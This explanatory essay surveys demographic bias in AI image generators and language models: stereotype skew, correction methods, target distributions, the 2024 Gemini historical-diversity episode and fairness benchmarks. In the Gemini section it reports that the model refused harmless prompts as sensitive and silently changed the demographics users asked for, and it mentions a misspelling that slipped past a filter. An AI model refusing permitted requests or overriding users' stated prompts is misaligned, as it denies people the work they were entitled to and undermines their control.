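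A larger w usually gives better-looking but less varied pictures. As a rough illustration, suppose that women make up 80% of the nurses in the training pictures and half of all the people in them. If guidance raises the odds to the power of 1 + w, then at w = 1 odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and 94% of the generated nurses are women.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, saw this pattern in small test models. The skew was smaller than in the training data when guidance was weak and larger when it was strong. In Stable Diffusion, they varied settings other than guidance. Using more steps to remove noise raised the share of lawyers who fitted the gender stereotype from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share kept rising after image quality had stopped improving.

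### Generated people and real ones

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) examines 3,200 pictures collected in January 2026 from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The prompts asked only for "a person," "someone," "an individual" or "a human being." Software classified 96% of the results as white, and it classified none of the people in Google's pictures as Black or Asian. OpenAI's model drew men 71% of the time, while Google's drew women 94% of the time. Small changes in wording had large effects. OpenAI's model drew a man in 99% of its pictures of "a human being" but in only 28% of its pictures of "someone."

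Generated images of people at work can be compared with real workforces. In the summer of 2025, *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial generators on the same 75 job prompts, none of which mentioned gender.

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
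| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The last row shows a slightly larger share of men than the workforce has, though the difference could be chance. If generators only exaggerated the most common case, the share would be smaller than in the workforce. The models seem to skew toward men in general as well as toward the stereotype.

An overall average can hide stereotyping. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 47% of its pictures, but only because it drew them in 96% of the male-typed jobs and 4% of the female-typed ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas was much more balanced, drawing men in 64% of the male-typed jobs and 38% of the female-typed ones. Contreras, who works for the company that makes the testing tool, treats this as evidence that developers can reduce the skew. Each model drew only one picture per job, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

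Newer versions of image generators don't reliably have better gender balance. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 pictures with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion and found men in 77%, 77%, 81% and 70% of them, respectively. Women are 48% of American scientists but were at most 18% of the generated ones. Midjourney, a commercial generator, produced a man in 74% of the 134 pictures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). The share was 82% when the prompt named the job and 66% when it described the work.

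How accurately generated pictures of doctors represent women depends on which doctors they are compared with. *Generative AI in Medicine*, a 2025 study by Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues, tested OpenAI's older DALL·E 2 by generating 100 pictures for each of 19 medical specialties. The pictures look fairly accurate when compared with practicing American physicians, with women underrepresented in six specialties and overrepresented in seven. The six included the three largest, with shortfalls of 18 percentage points in internal medicine, 18 in family medicine and 27 in pediatrics. The pictures look out of date when compared with doctors still in training, who are more often women. By that comparison, women were underrepresented in 12 specialties.

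Other studies of generated pictures of doctors found too many men in some cases and too few in others. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, two generators drew men in 82% of pictures across 30 British specialties, although men were 47% of the doctors in the National Health Service data. Neither generator drew any female general practitioners. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69% of the generated eye doctors were men, compared with 73% of real ones in the United States. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* found that men made up an average of 68.5% of the anesthesia, pain and intensive care staff in 4,400 pictures, and up to 90% of those in leadership roles.

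Women are 27% of American physicians in adult critical care. According to *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, they were 78% of those drawn by DALL·E 3, 20% by Stable Diffusion 3 and 9% by Midjourney 6. OpenAI had tried to diversify DALL·E 3's output, and its prompt rewriting may explain the 78%. The model's defaults may also have contributed, since OpenAI's system card acknowledged that it tended to draw people who looked white, female and young.

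These studies extend work from 2023. Gupta and Brown report that Bianchi and colleagues found historical stereotypes in DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion pictures of jobs, and that Luccioni and colleagues found mostly white and male figures across 150 occupations. Roos and colleagues caution that a gap between such pictures and the real workforce doesn't show whether the model exaggerated a pattern in its training data or merely reproduced it. A developer needs to know which before choosing a remedy.

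### Whether the pictures change what viewers believe

One argument for correcting the skew is that people who keep seeing male surgeons will come to expect them. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance. Viewers showed less racial and gender bias after seeing a diverse set of generated faces, and more after seeing a less diverse set. Labeling the faces as AI-generated made no detectable difference.

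The best-measured effect of AI-generated faces on people's decisions concerns attractiveness rather than job stereotypes. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone assessed the same 12 real candidates, but some participants also saw profiles with AI-generated faces, while the others saw only photographs of real people. Participants who had seen the AI faces advanced 72.5% of the 12 candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. They also rated these candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, where average ratings were a little above 5.

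The researchers had picked AI faces that earlier raters found very attractive, averaging 5.75 out of 7 compared with 2.99 for the real faces. Ordinary generated faces might have a smaller effect. The experiment also covered only one job and one session, so it can't show whether years of seeing male surgeons would discourage a girl from becoming a surgeon or make a patient distrust a female surgeon. Those effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for them.

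Developers have a reason to adjust who appears even without evidence that the images influence what people believe. A hospital that wants a picture for a leaflet has a poor selection if all ten results show men.

Changing how often a group appears also doesn't change how the generator portrays it. Alvero and colleagues used software trained on human ratings of attractiveness to score faces from 27 generators. On their main measure, generated white faces scored 0.61 standard deviations above generated Black faces, compared with a gap of 0.23 in photographs of real people. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothes.

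### Where a correction can enter

Developers can first intervene in the training data, by adding pictures of underrepresented people, removing other pictures or giving some more weight. Since simple counts predict most of the gender skew, this addresses much of the cause, but balancing the totals isn't enough. AlDahoul and colleagues found men and women equally common in a sample of 88,714 training pictures, yet the version of Stable Diffusion they tested drew men in 65% of its pictures of "a person." The pictures would have to be balanced within each job, and among those with plain captions that resemble prompts. Someone must also label the pictures, and the two people who checked Girrbach and colleagues' race labels often disagreed. Developers must then retrain the model after every change.

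Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of pictures, costs less. AlDahoul and colleagues generated pictures of people in 21 jobs for each combination of six racial groups and two genders, then used them to train 12 small add-ons for the model. For each request, their system picks an add-on at random, with probabilities that match the target distribution. When they gave each add-on an equal chance, the standard deviation of the gender shares across a set of prompts fell from 40.3 to 2.7. The method also worked for jobs and traits outside the fine-tuning set, including "criminal" and "terrorist."

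The method's drawback is that its random choice doesn't depend on the prompt's content, which makes it a context-blind correction. It would treat a request for medieval Japanese farmers the same way as a request for a pharmacist.

Developers can also intervene while the model generates an image. Weaker guidance and fewer steps make unusual cases more likely to appear and require no training, but they only weaken the model's default. The share of stereotypical lawyers, for example, fell from 98.7% to 94.9%, an improvement few users would notice. Fair Diffusion, a 2023 method that Gupta and Brown describe, instead steers the output toward a more even mix.

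Rewriting the prompt is the easiest step to add because it leaves the generator unchanged. Software inserts "a woman" or "a South Asian man" into the request before the generator receives it, as it did with DALL·E 3. When OpenAI announced its technique for DALL·E 2 in 2022, it didn't explain how the technique worked, but it reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure measures whether the images looked diverse, not whether diversity suited the request.

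Adding words to a prompt can have strong and uneven effects on who appears in the images. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compares plain job prompts with altered ones in several generators. The samples were tiny, so the table shows only the rough size of the changes.

| Generator and job | Women, plain prompt | Women, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% |
| Google's Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% |
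| FLUX.1, nurse | 100% | 100% |
| FLUX.1, software engineer | 0% | 43% |
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% | 100% |

Rewriting prompts changed Imagen's images of chief executives from all white to none white, so it can replace one uniform result with another. To get a particular mix, a developer has to vary the added words randomly between requests and then count who appears. The rewriter also has to detect when a request already implies who belongs in the picture, which Google's Gemini failed to do with German soldiers. One way to detect this is to check the facts behind a prompt before rewriting it.

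Users normally see only the picture, so they can't tell which of these steps produced it. Researchers who test current systems mostly can't tell either. Balestri treated both companies' models as black boxes, and Contreras could only guess that prompt rewriting or filtering explained Nova Canvas's results. Alvero and colleagues couldn't say why newer releases differed from older ones, because developers change the data, tuning and filters all at once.

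OpenAI said in 2022 that it wanted its pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In Balestri's test, which sent plain requests through the interface for software developers, 97% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures were white and 0.4% were Asian. Whatever adjustment OpenAI now makes had little visible effect on those requests. Its consumer apps may handle prompts differently.

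### Four targets for "a nurse"

Every method that aims at a particular mix of people needs a target distribution. Suppose a user types "a nurse" and gets four pictures. Women are 87% of registered nurses in the United States, according to the government figures that Gupta and Brown use. In pictures from the four versions of Stable Diffusion, 58% to 65% of nurses are women. The table also includes an invented country where women are 60% of nurses. In the last row, the generator starts from the American shares but replaces one woman with a man whenever all four pictures would show women.

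| Target | Women per 100 nurses | Chance that all four are women |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion) | 58–65 | 11–18% |
| Equal shares | 50 | 6% |
| Real shares, United States | 87 | 57% |
| User's country (invented) | 60 | 13% |
| Variety within each set | 73 | 0% |

Whether a correction should add women or remove them can depend on the target. Stable Diffusion draws too many female nurses if the goal is equal numbers of men and women, but 22 to 29 percentage points too few if the goal is to match the share of women among American nurses. For programmers, both goals require fewer men, because the models drew men in 97% to 100% of pictures and men are 78% of the real workforce. A developer who tests a correction only on programmers could miss that the two goals can require opposite changes.

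The best argument for equal shares is that a picture of an unnamed nurse isn't a claim about the workforce, so it doesn't have to reflect past hiring. Developers also don't need to find labor statistics for every job. Equal shares are simple to set for two genders but harder for race, because someone must choose the groups. AlDahoul and colleagues used six, which gives each about 17% of the pictures, and splitting one group in two would change every group's share. The averaged lung function norm has the same weakness, since it depends on which four groups its makers chose to weight equally.

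Real shares suit a user who wants a believable picture of a profession, and they give critics something to check. They also seem to be popular. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* takes its title from the result of a preregistered survey, which asked a representative American sample what share of women they thought appropriate in AI images of various groups and what they believed the real share to be. But developers still have to choose which real share to use. Sutera and colleagues got different answers for practicing doctors and doctors in training. The word "cleaner" could mean janitors, who are about 29% women in the United States, or housekeepers, who are about 89%.

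Matching the user's country addresses the complaint that one company's idea of normal shouldn't apply worldwide. The choice of country matters in practice. Earlier research found that generators were more skewed than the American workforce, but *BAFIS* (2026), a German study, did not find them more skewed than German labor statistics. For a British clinic, the useful comparison is with British doctors. However, a user in Norway may be illustrating a story set in Nigeria, and a strict national target would rarely show members of small minorities, even to users who belong to them.

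Developers can aim for variety within a set of images because one picture can't represent a profession. If a set shows four different nurses, the user can pick the one that fits, and the developer doesn't have to guess. This sacrifices some accuracy, since a set of four that always includes a man is at least 25% male, about twice the real share among American nurses. A set of eight with one man is 12.5% male, which is close to the real share. Variety within a set doesn't help a user who asks for only one picture. The system could vary its answers across users, but it would then need one of the other targets again.

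For a single picture with no other context, matching a profession's real demographics makes the most sense when the user wants to show the profession as it is, as in a news article about nursing. Equal shares of each group, or variety, make more sense for a recruitment poster. The study of ophthalmologists similarly concludes that whether an output is biased depends on its use. A two-word prompt seldom reveals the use, so the developer has to choose a default.

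### The objection that this imposes the developer's values

On one view, developers should not adjust who appears in generated images. A user who asks for a picture of a nurse hasn't asked for the company's opinion about nursing, and any demographic target the developers choose puts their own values into other people's pictures.

The usual reply is that an unadjusted model has a default too. It depends on who posted pictures on the web, how they captioned them, and which settings engineers chose to make the results look good. Asked for "a human being," OpenAI's model drew a man 99% of the time and Google's drew a woman 87% of the time, and it is hard to see how both could be neutral. Even a single model has no obvious natural state. Roos and colleagues found that the same trained model exaggerated or reduced the skew depending on its settings, and they ask which settings show what it really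 learned.

This reply refutes the claim that doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular adjustment. It also leaves part of the objection unanswered. An unplanned default is different from a hidden instruction that changes a user's prompt, because the user may have meant exactly what they wrote. Developers can address that complaint by showing the rewritten prompt, publishing the target and letting users change it. AlDahoul and colleagues built a system that lets users set the demographic mix themselves. Most people will still type a short prompt and accept the result, so who appears in their images will depend on the developer's default.

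## Image adjustments that ignored history: the Gemini case and the measured cost

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Three weeks later, it stopped the generator from drawing people because users had found that it diversified the people in historical scenes, including scenes where the real participants were nearly all white. Researchers have since tried to measure how much this kind of adjustment reduces accuracy.

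### What users asked for and what they got

A former Google employee helped start the argument by posting that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist." Robertson's *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* reports that he showed results for prompts such as "a Swedish woman." Other users, many of them on the political right, then tried historical subjects. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people* (2024) explains that one user got pictures of German soldiers by misspelling "soldier," which bypassed a filter meant to block Nazi images.

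The table combines results from Robertson and from The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024).

| Request | People in the pictures |
|---|---|
| A German soldier from 1943 | A white man, a Black man and an Asian woman |
| A portrait of a Founding Father of America | A Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man |
| The Founding Fathers | Groups of almost exclusively white men |
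| A US senator from the 1800s | Three women of color and an Asian American man |
| An engineer, a teacher, a handsome man | White people |

The third and fifth rows come from reporters who tried Gemini themselves during the uproar, and they show that it sometimes drew white people. Users had shared the most absurd results, which can't show how often such results occurred, and Google gave no figure.

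On February 21, Google said that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here." The next day it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). The following week its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised a relaunch within weeks, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024).

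Six months later, in August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that a new model, Imagen 3, would generate images of people for paying customers who wrote in English. It would not depict children or photorealistic, identifiable individuals. 9to5Google reported that some free accounts got the feature in early 2025.

### The two faults Google named

Google's fullest account of the problem is *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a blog post by a senior vice president. Raghavan explains that Google had tuned the feature, which ran on Imagen 2, to show a range of people when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog," or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced what the user asked for. Google therefore wanted the adjustment to depend on context, but the tuning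 "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range," so in those cases the adjustment applied regardless of context.

The second fault, Raghavan wrote, was that the model became more cautious over time and began to refuse harmless prompts as sensitive. Robertson saw this when Gemini's desktop version would not draw "an American president from the 1800s," while a colleague could still generate the German soldiers on a phone.

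Each fault made the other worse. Users can normally override a default they dislike by being more specific, but Gemini often refused requests for white subjects. Someone who got the wrong default and then a refusal could easily conclude that Google had a policy against drawing white people. Raghavan denied that Google wanted to refuse images of any group.

He did not say how the tuning worked, and AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called his account a partial explanation. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two guesses. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous." Or Gemini might have generated more images than it displayed and put those with darker-skinned people first. Google declined to answer the newspaper's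 questions.

Prompt rewriting is a more likely explanation than sorting, which can only choose among pictures the generator has already made. If one in 100 of the generator's German soldiers weren't white, a batch of ten would include a non-white soldier less than 10% of the time, so sorting alone would rarely fill a set with them. Gemini also described its senators as "diverse," a word the user hadn't typed. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) suggested that the mechanism resembled the rewriting in DALL·E 3. Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, based on interviews with unnamed employees, described a complicated "diversity architecture" and reported that Google knew before the launch that this architecture hurt performance. Google has confirmed neither claim.

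### Ideology, carelessness or a clumsy fix

Many critics blamed Google's politics. Elon Musk called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational," according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, at first suspected that Google was just afraid of criticism. He changed his mind after seeing written answers from Gemini that gave no verdict on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. Thompson concluded that people at Google felt obliged to tell users what to believe, and he wanted the company to remove them and any managers who had let them, including Pichai if necessary. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees similarly complained of a culture that put diversity ideology ahead of excellence.

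The best evidence for this view is how easy the fault was to find. Thompson quotes the statistician Nate Silver's argument that asking for Vikings is "the base case, not an edge case." Anyone who tried a few historical prompts before the launch would have seen the problem, so perhaps the people who saw it approved of it or were afraid to object. But accounts of office culture can't show what the people who built this feature intended. The written answers are also weak evidence about the pictures, since tuning that affects who appears in images doesn't explain a reply about net neutrality.

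Mitchell, writing in Time, blames poor engineering. She argues that Google foresaw that its generator would draw too many white people but failed to consider other requests, such as historical scenes, and then applied one rule to everything. Mitchell has a quarrel with Google, which fired her, but her explanation closely matches the fault that Raghavan admitted. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, also thought the refusals looked like a bug rather than a policy. Silver's point doesn't count against this reading, because a careless team can miss the base case too.

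Others stress that Google was trying to fix a real problem. Phan argues in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* that companies patch prompts because collecting better data raises its own ethical problems and retraining a model is often impractical. She calls such patches brittle. A patch meant to counter a skew toward white people will make errors in the opposite direction wherever it doesn't belong, whatever its makers' politics. We therefore can't infer from the direction of Gemini's errors whether ideology caused them.

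Phan also describes the outcry as white paranoia, which is unfair to some of the people who complained. Robertson quotes one who posted the images of German soldiers but thought that showing diversity was good "in certain cases." People who care about discrimination also had reason to object. No woman served in the US Senate until 1922, so a picture of women of color as senators in the 1800s hides the fact that the country kept them out.

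Google's own account directly supports only one of these explanations, poor engineering. The skew in earlier generators explains why the company intervened. Ideology may have made people less willing to question the results, but the public evidence for that comes mostly from anonymous or former staff.

### What a diversity prompt costs

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much diversity adjustments reduce factual accuracy. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating images of people, so they used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, measures demographic factuality, or how closely the people depicted match the real composition of the group or event named.

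It covers 756 groups of people who took part in historical events, 600 for testing race and 156 for testing gender. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then used passages from Wikipedia to label which races or genders took part and which was most common. Two people checked a sample of 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

Wan and colleagues asked each generator for the faces of representative people in each group, with and without one of two diversity instructions. The first asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups." The second added the condition "if all individuals can be" members of the group regardless of race or gender. The FairFace software then sorted the faces into two genders and seven racial categories.

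An example makes three of the four measures easier to follow. Suppose the real participants were all white, and the picture shows three white people, one Black person and one East Asian person.

- Dominant accuracy is the share of the seven racial groups that the picture correctly shows as most common or not most common. White people are the most common in both, so the score is 7/7, or 100%.
- Involved accuracy is the share of groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. It wrongly includes two, so the score is 5/7, or 71%.
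- Diversity divergence is the number of groups shown minus the number that took part, divided by seven. Here it is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%, and zero is ideal.

The fourth, an F1 score, combines the errors of adding a group that wasn't there and omitting one that was.

These measures can understate how inaccurate a picture is. If everyone in the picture were Black, both accuracy scores would be 71% and the divergence would be zero, even though everyone's race would be wrong.

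The table shows the results for DALL·E 3.

| | No instruction | "Diverse groups" | "If all individuals can be" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: dominant accuracy | 77.4% | 72.3% | 72.2% |
| Race: involved accuracy | 64.9% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Race: diversity divergence | 19.0% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Gender: dominant accuracy | 82.8% | — | 81.3% |
| Gender: involved accuracy | 78.4% | — | 69.7% |
| Gender: diversity divergence | 5.2% | — | 21.1% |

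The gaps are there because Wan and colleagues report the same four gender figures, to two decimal places, for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion under the first instruction, so one row is probably a copying error.

They summarize the effect as a 181.66% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity and an 11.03% fall in factual accuracy. The first figure is the average of four relative increases for DALL·E 3, which are 50% and 63% for race and 305% and 309% for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because the starting value was only 5.2%, and the 309% comes from the suspect row. Without that row, the average is 139%. The accuracy figure depends less on the suspect row. Averaging the relative falls in involved accuracy the same way gives 11.4% with the row and 12.3% without it.

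Without an instruction, DALL·E 3 drew an average of 1.3 more racial groups per picture than had taken part, and this excess rose to between 2.0 and 2.2 with an instruction. For gender, the excess rose from about 10 per 100 pictures to 42.

So the generator was often wrong before anyone told it to diversify. Its involved accuracy for race was 64.9%, lower than the 71% it would get for drawing an all-white group as entirely Black. Some of the error may come from OpenAI's prompt rewriting, which Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoided in their experiment for *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* by using a different generator. But Stable Diffusion, which doesn't rewrite prompts, scored a similar 63.7%.

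FairFace probably causes some of the errors too. If it labels one white delegate Latino, the picture is counted as including a group it doesn't show. Such mistakes affect pictures made with and without an instruction, so the changes between columns are more reliable than the scores themselves.

The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the rest, the added groups may have actually taken part in the events shown. Wan and colleagues also reduced the errors by giving the system historical facts before it generated an image.

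### What later tests found

DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 are now old models. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested nine generators, including Imagen 3, on 60 short prompts. For 20 prompts, such as "farmer," the ideal was a full range of people. The other 40, such as "pope" and "samurai," described people of a fixed gender or race. Each generator made 100 pictures per prompt.

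They scored precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the pictures, and recall is the share of the groups that belong in the pictures that are actually shown. If pictures of popes include men and women, precision for gender is 50%. If pictures of chief executives include only men, precision is 100% but recall is 50%.

Nearly all the generators had high precision and low recall, so they rarely added people who didn't belong but often left out people who did. Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It made more of Gemini's kind of error, adding people who didn't belong, but it also had the best recall and the best combined score. The combined score weights the two errors equally, which is a value judgment. Someone who thinks historically false images are worse than images that leave out people who belong in the present would rank Firefly lower.

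In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) looked for historical errors in pictures made without any diversity instruction. They prompted three freely available models for "a person" doing each of 100 everyday activities in 10 periods from the 17th century to the 21st, generating 30,000 pictures. Software flagged anachronisms in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures set in the 19th century and 25% of its pictures set in the 1930s. Errors across the three models included headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. The software agreed with human judges 75% of the time, so these rates are approximate.

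The gender and race of the people shown were often implausible too. FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking in earlier centuries, but too many women in 17th- and 18th-century scenes of education. All three models generally drew too many white people, with sudden jumps in other groups for farming and religion. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suspect that the models rely on associations with the activity and give too little weight to the date. They compared the images with GPT-4o's estimates of who plausibly did each activity. They checked these estimates against real statistics for only three areas of life, and call them a coarse approximation.

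Turning off a diversity intervention therefore doesn't make a generator historically accurate, and may only make its errors less noticeable. Balestri found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image draws almost only white people by default. A model with that default could draw the German soldiers of 1943 correctly without any information about them. A better test would include events whose participants were mostly not white or were racially mixed.

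### When the record allows more than one answer

Some of the images that angered people were less inaccurate than they seemed. The Washington Post notes that Viking trade routes reached Turkey and North Africa, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but several African cardinals were considered possible successors to Pope Francis. An image of "a pope" should therefore show a man, but his race depends on whether the user means a past pope or a possible one.

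Proportion matters as well. Two Black men served in the US Senate in the 1870s, so a Black man is a possible answer to "a US senator from the 1800s," but including one in every set of four would greatly exaggerate their share. DoFaiR's scores would barely reflect this, because its involved accuracy measures only whether a group is present and its dominant accuracy measures only which group is largest. Benchmarks can also understate a group's diversity. Friedrich and colleagues list the Roman legionary among the subjects with a fixed race, although Rome recruited soldiers from North Africa and the Middle East.

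For other subjects, the evidence is disputed or missing. Shaw and colleagues cite Jesus as someone whose appearance is disputed, and they point out that people with power have shaped the historical record itself. A benchmark built on Wikipedia reflects whatever Wikipedia's editors have agreed on. That is good enough for the German army or the Constitutional Convention, where no serious account supports the images Gemini generated. For a disputed subject, a generator could reasonably show several defensible versions, but it should include an explanation of why they differ.

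Fiction is a different case. Shaw and colleagues cite the musical *Hamilton*, which cast people of color as the American founders to wide acclaim. Its audience knew that the casting was deliberate, whereas Gemini's users asked for a founder and Google chose the founder's race without telling them.

Shaw and colleagues tested how much such context matters with 29 university students, who each built a collage of ten pictures on a subject such as a historical event. One version of the software silently diversified prompts, using instructions that OpenAI had allegedly written for DALL·E. Another offered several interpretations of the subject, each with a reason and a Wikipedia source. Students gave diversity as a reason for 28% of the pictures they added with the silent version and 48% with the version that offered interpretations. They also felt less in control with the silent version than with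 software that left their prompts alone. The study was small, but one student's reactions illustrate the difference. She resisted racially diverse pictures of the signing of the Declaration of Independence when they came without explanation. When the other version showed her people who weren't white and cited Haiti's declaration, she realized she had assumed the prompt meant the American one.

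## Language models: ignoring relevant group differences and applying irrelevant ones

Language models sometimes treat groups alike even though the relevant facts differ, much as Gemini's image generator did when it put people into historical scenes where they didn't belong. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and that Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch, an English actor, to play the last emperor of China. Language models also make the opposite mistake and let race or sex affect answers to questions where they are irrelevant, such as whether to interview a job applicant. An instruction that reduces one of these mistakes can increase the other.

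### A test with two kinds of questions

Most fairness tests can't detect a model that treats groups alike when it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 tests from before August 2024 and found that 32 rewarded models for treating every group the same. Only three tests both required the model to distinguish between groups and made clear whether they concerned facts or values. A typical test swaps "woman" for "man" in a prompt and counts any change in the answer as bias. Wang and colleagues attribute this approach's popularity partly to convenience, since software can swap the words and compare the answers without any knowledge of law or history.

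Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, or 16,000 in all. Four sets ask about facts and four about values.

| Set | What a typical question asks |
|---|---|
| Religion (fact) | Which of two countries had a larger share of Christians in 2010 |
| Occupation (fact) | Which racial group was overrepresented among social service assistants in 2020 |
| Law (fact) | To which religious group a synagogue could limit its search for a new director |
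| Asylum (fact) | Which religious group's members had a better case in 2014 for US asylum because of persecution in Mexico |
| Harmful assumptions (value) | Whether it is worse to assume that a man in a wheelchair or a man with a new briefcase couldn't follow a discussion |
| Offensive statements (value) | Whether the same joke does more harm when it is about Africans or Europeans |
| Affirmative action (value) | Whether to make a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white management analysts |
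| Cultural appropriation (value) | Whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party |

Every question also offers a third answer, that the groups don't differ or that they deserve the same treatment. That answer is correct for half of the questions in each set, so a model can't do well by always picking a group or by never picking one. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* describes two questions from the affirmative action set. In one, about college teachers, the correct answer is an effort to recruit Black Americans, who are severely underrepresented in that job. In the other, about sewing machine operators, neither group needs an initiative because the workforce is already fairly balanced.

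Some question sets have less variety than their size suggests. Wang and colleagues wrote the legal questions by hand from case law and reached 1,000 by rephrasing 66 scenarios about 15 times each. They widened their margins of error to account for the repetition.

### How the two metrics work

Suppose an invented model answers 1,000 questions of each kind. In the first row of the table, group 1 is always the correct answer.

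| | Picks group 1 | Picks group 2 | Picks neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ | A = 600 | B = 100 | C = 300 |
| Groups don't differ | D = 150 | E = 50 | F = 800 |

Difference awareness is the share of questions about real differences that the model gets right:

DiffAware = A/(A + B + C) = 600/1,000 = 0.60

Contextual awareness measures how often the model is right to distinguish between groups:

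CtxtAware = A/(A + D + E) = 600/800 = 0.75

Random guessing scores one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a difference, scores a perfect 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware. A model that never picks a group scores 0 on DiffAware, and its CtxtAware is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

The two scores make sense only when read together, because CtxtAware is easy to misread. It leaves out C, so a model that almost never distinguishes between groups can get a perfect score if it is right on the few occasions when it does. It also leaves out B, so picking the wrong group does not lower the score.

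### High scores on old tests, lower ones here

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families between September and December 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o were the fairest on two popular older tests, scoring 0.95 to 1.0 and 0.97 to 0.99. On the new sets, they rarely scored above 0.75 on either metric.

More capable models tended to have higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that DiffAware scores depend more on how developers train a model to behave than on how much it knows. They compared only ten models, so they could easily have missed a moderate link between capability and DiffAware.

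They then added instructions against bias, which are popular because they require no retraining. They tried four, including one stating that it was illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. In three of the larger models, these instructions lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, by much more on questions of value than on questions of fact. On a question of fact, for example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being instructed to be fair.

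People can disagree about whether a lower score on the value questions is a loss, but a model that stops answering a factual question correctly has become less accurate. The instructions apply the same correction regardless of context, and anyone can add them with one sentence. Asylum was the exception, where the instructions sometimes helped. Wang and colleagues think the models may have treated fairness as a reason to grant asylum to one group rather than refuse both.

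Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences had the reverse effect, raising DiffAware and lowering CtxtAware. A general instruction can make a model more or less willing to distinguish between groups, but it doesn't tell the model when to do so.

### Whether the value questions have right answers

Someone who opposes racial preferences in hiring would answer "no additional effort is needed" to every question in the affirmative action set and get a DiffAware score of 0, even if they knew exactly which occupations have few Black workers. On these questions, the metric partly measures agreement with a contested political view.

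Wang and colleagues reply that any test of values has to be based on some value, and that its designers should state which one. Older tests were also based on values, often unstated. DiscrimEval, one of the two tests on which GPT-4o did well, assumes that a person should be equally willing to date people of any age, gender or race. Wang and colleagues point to the philosopher John Rawls for guidance on when to treat groups differently. He argued that social and economic inequalities should be arranged to benefit the least advantaged most. Wang and colleagues tell users with other values to choose only the sets those users accept, and they advise against averaging across sets.

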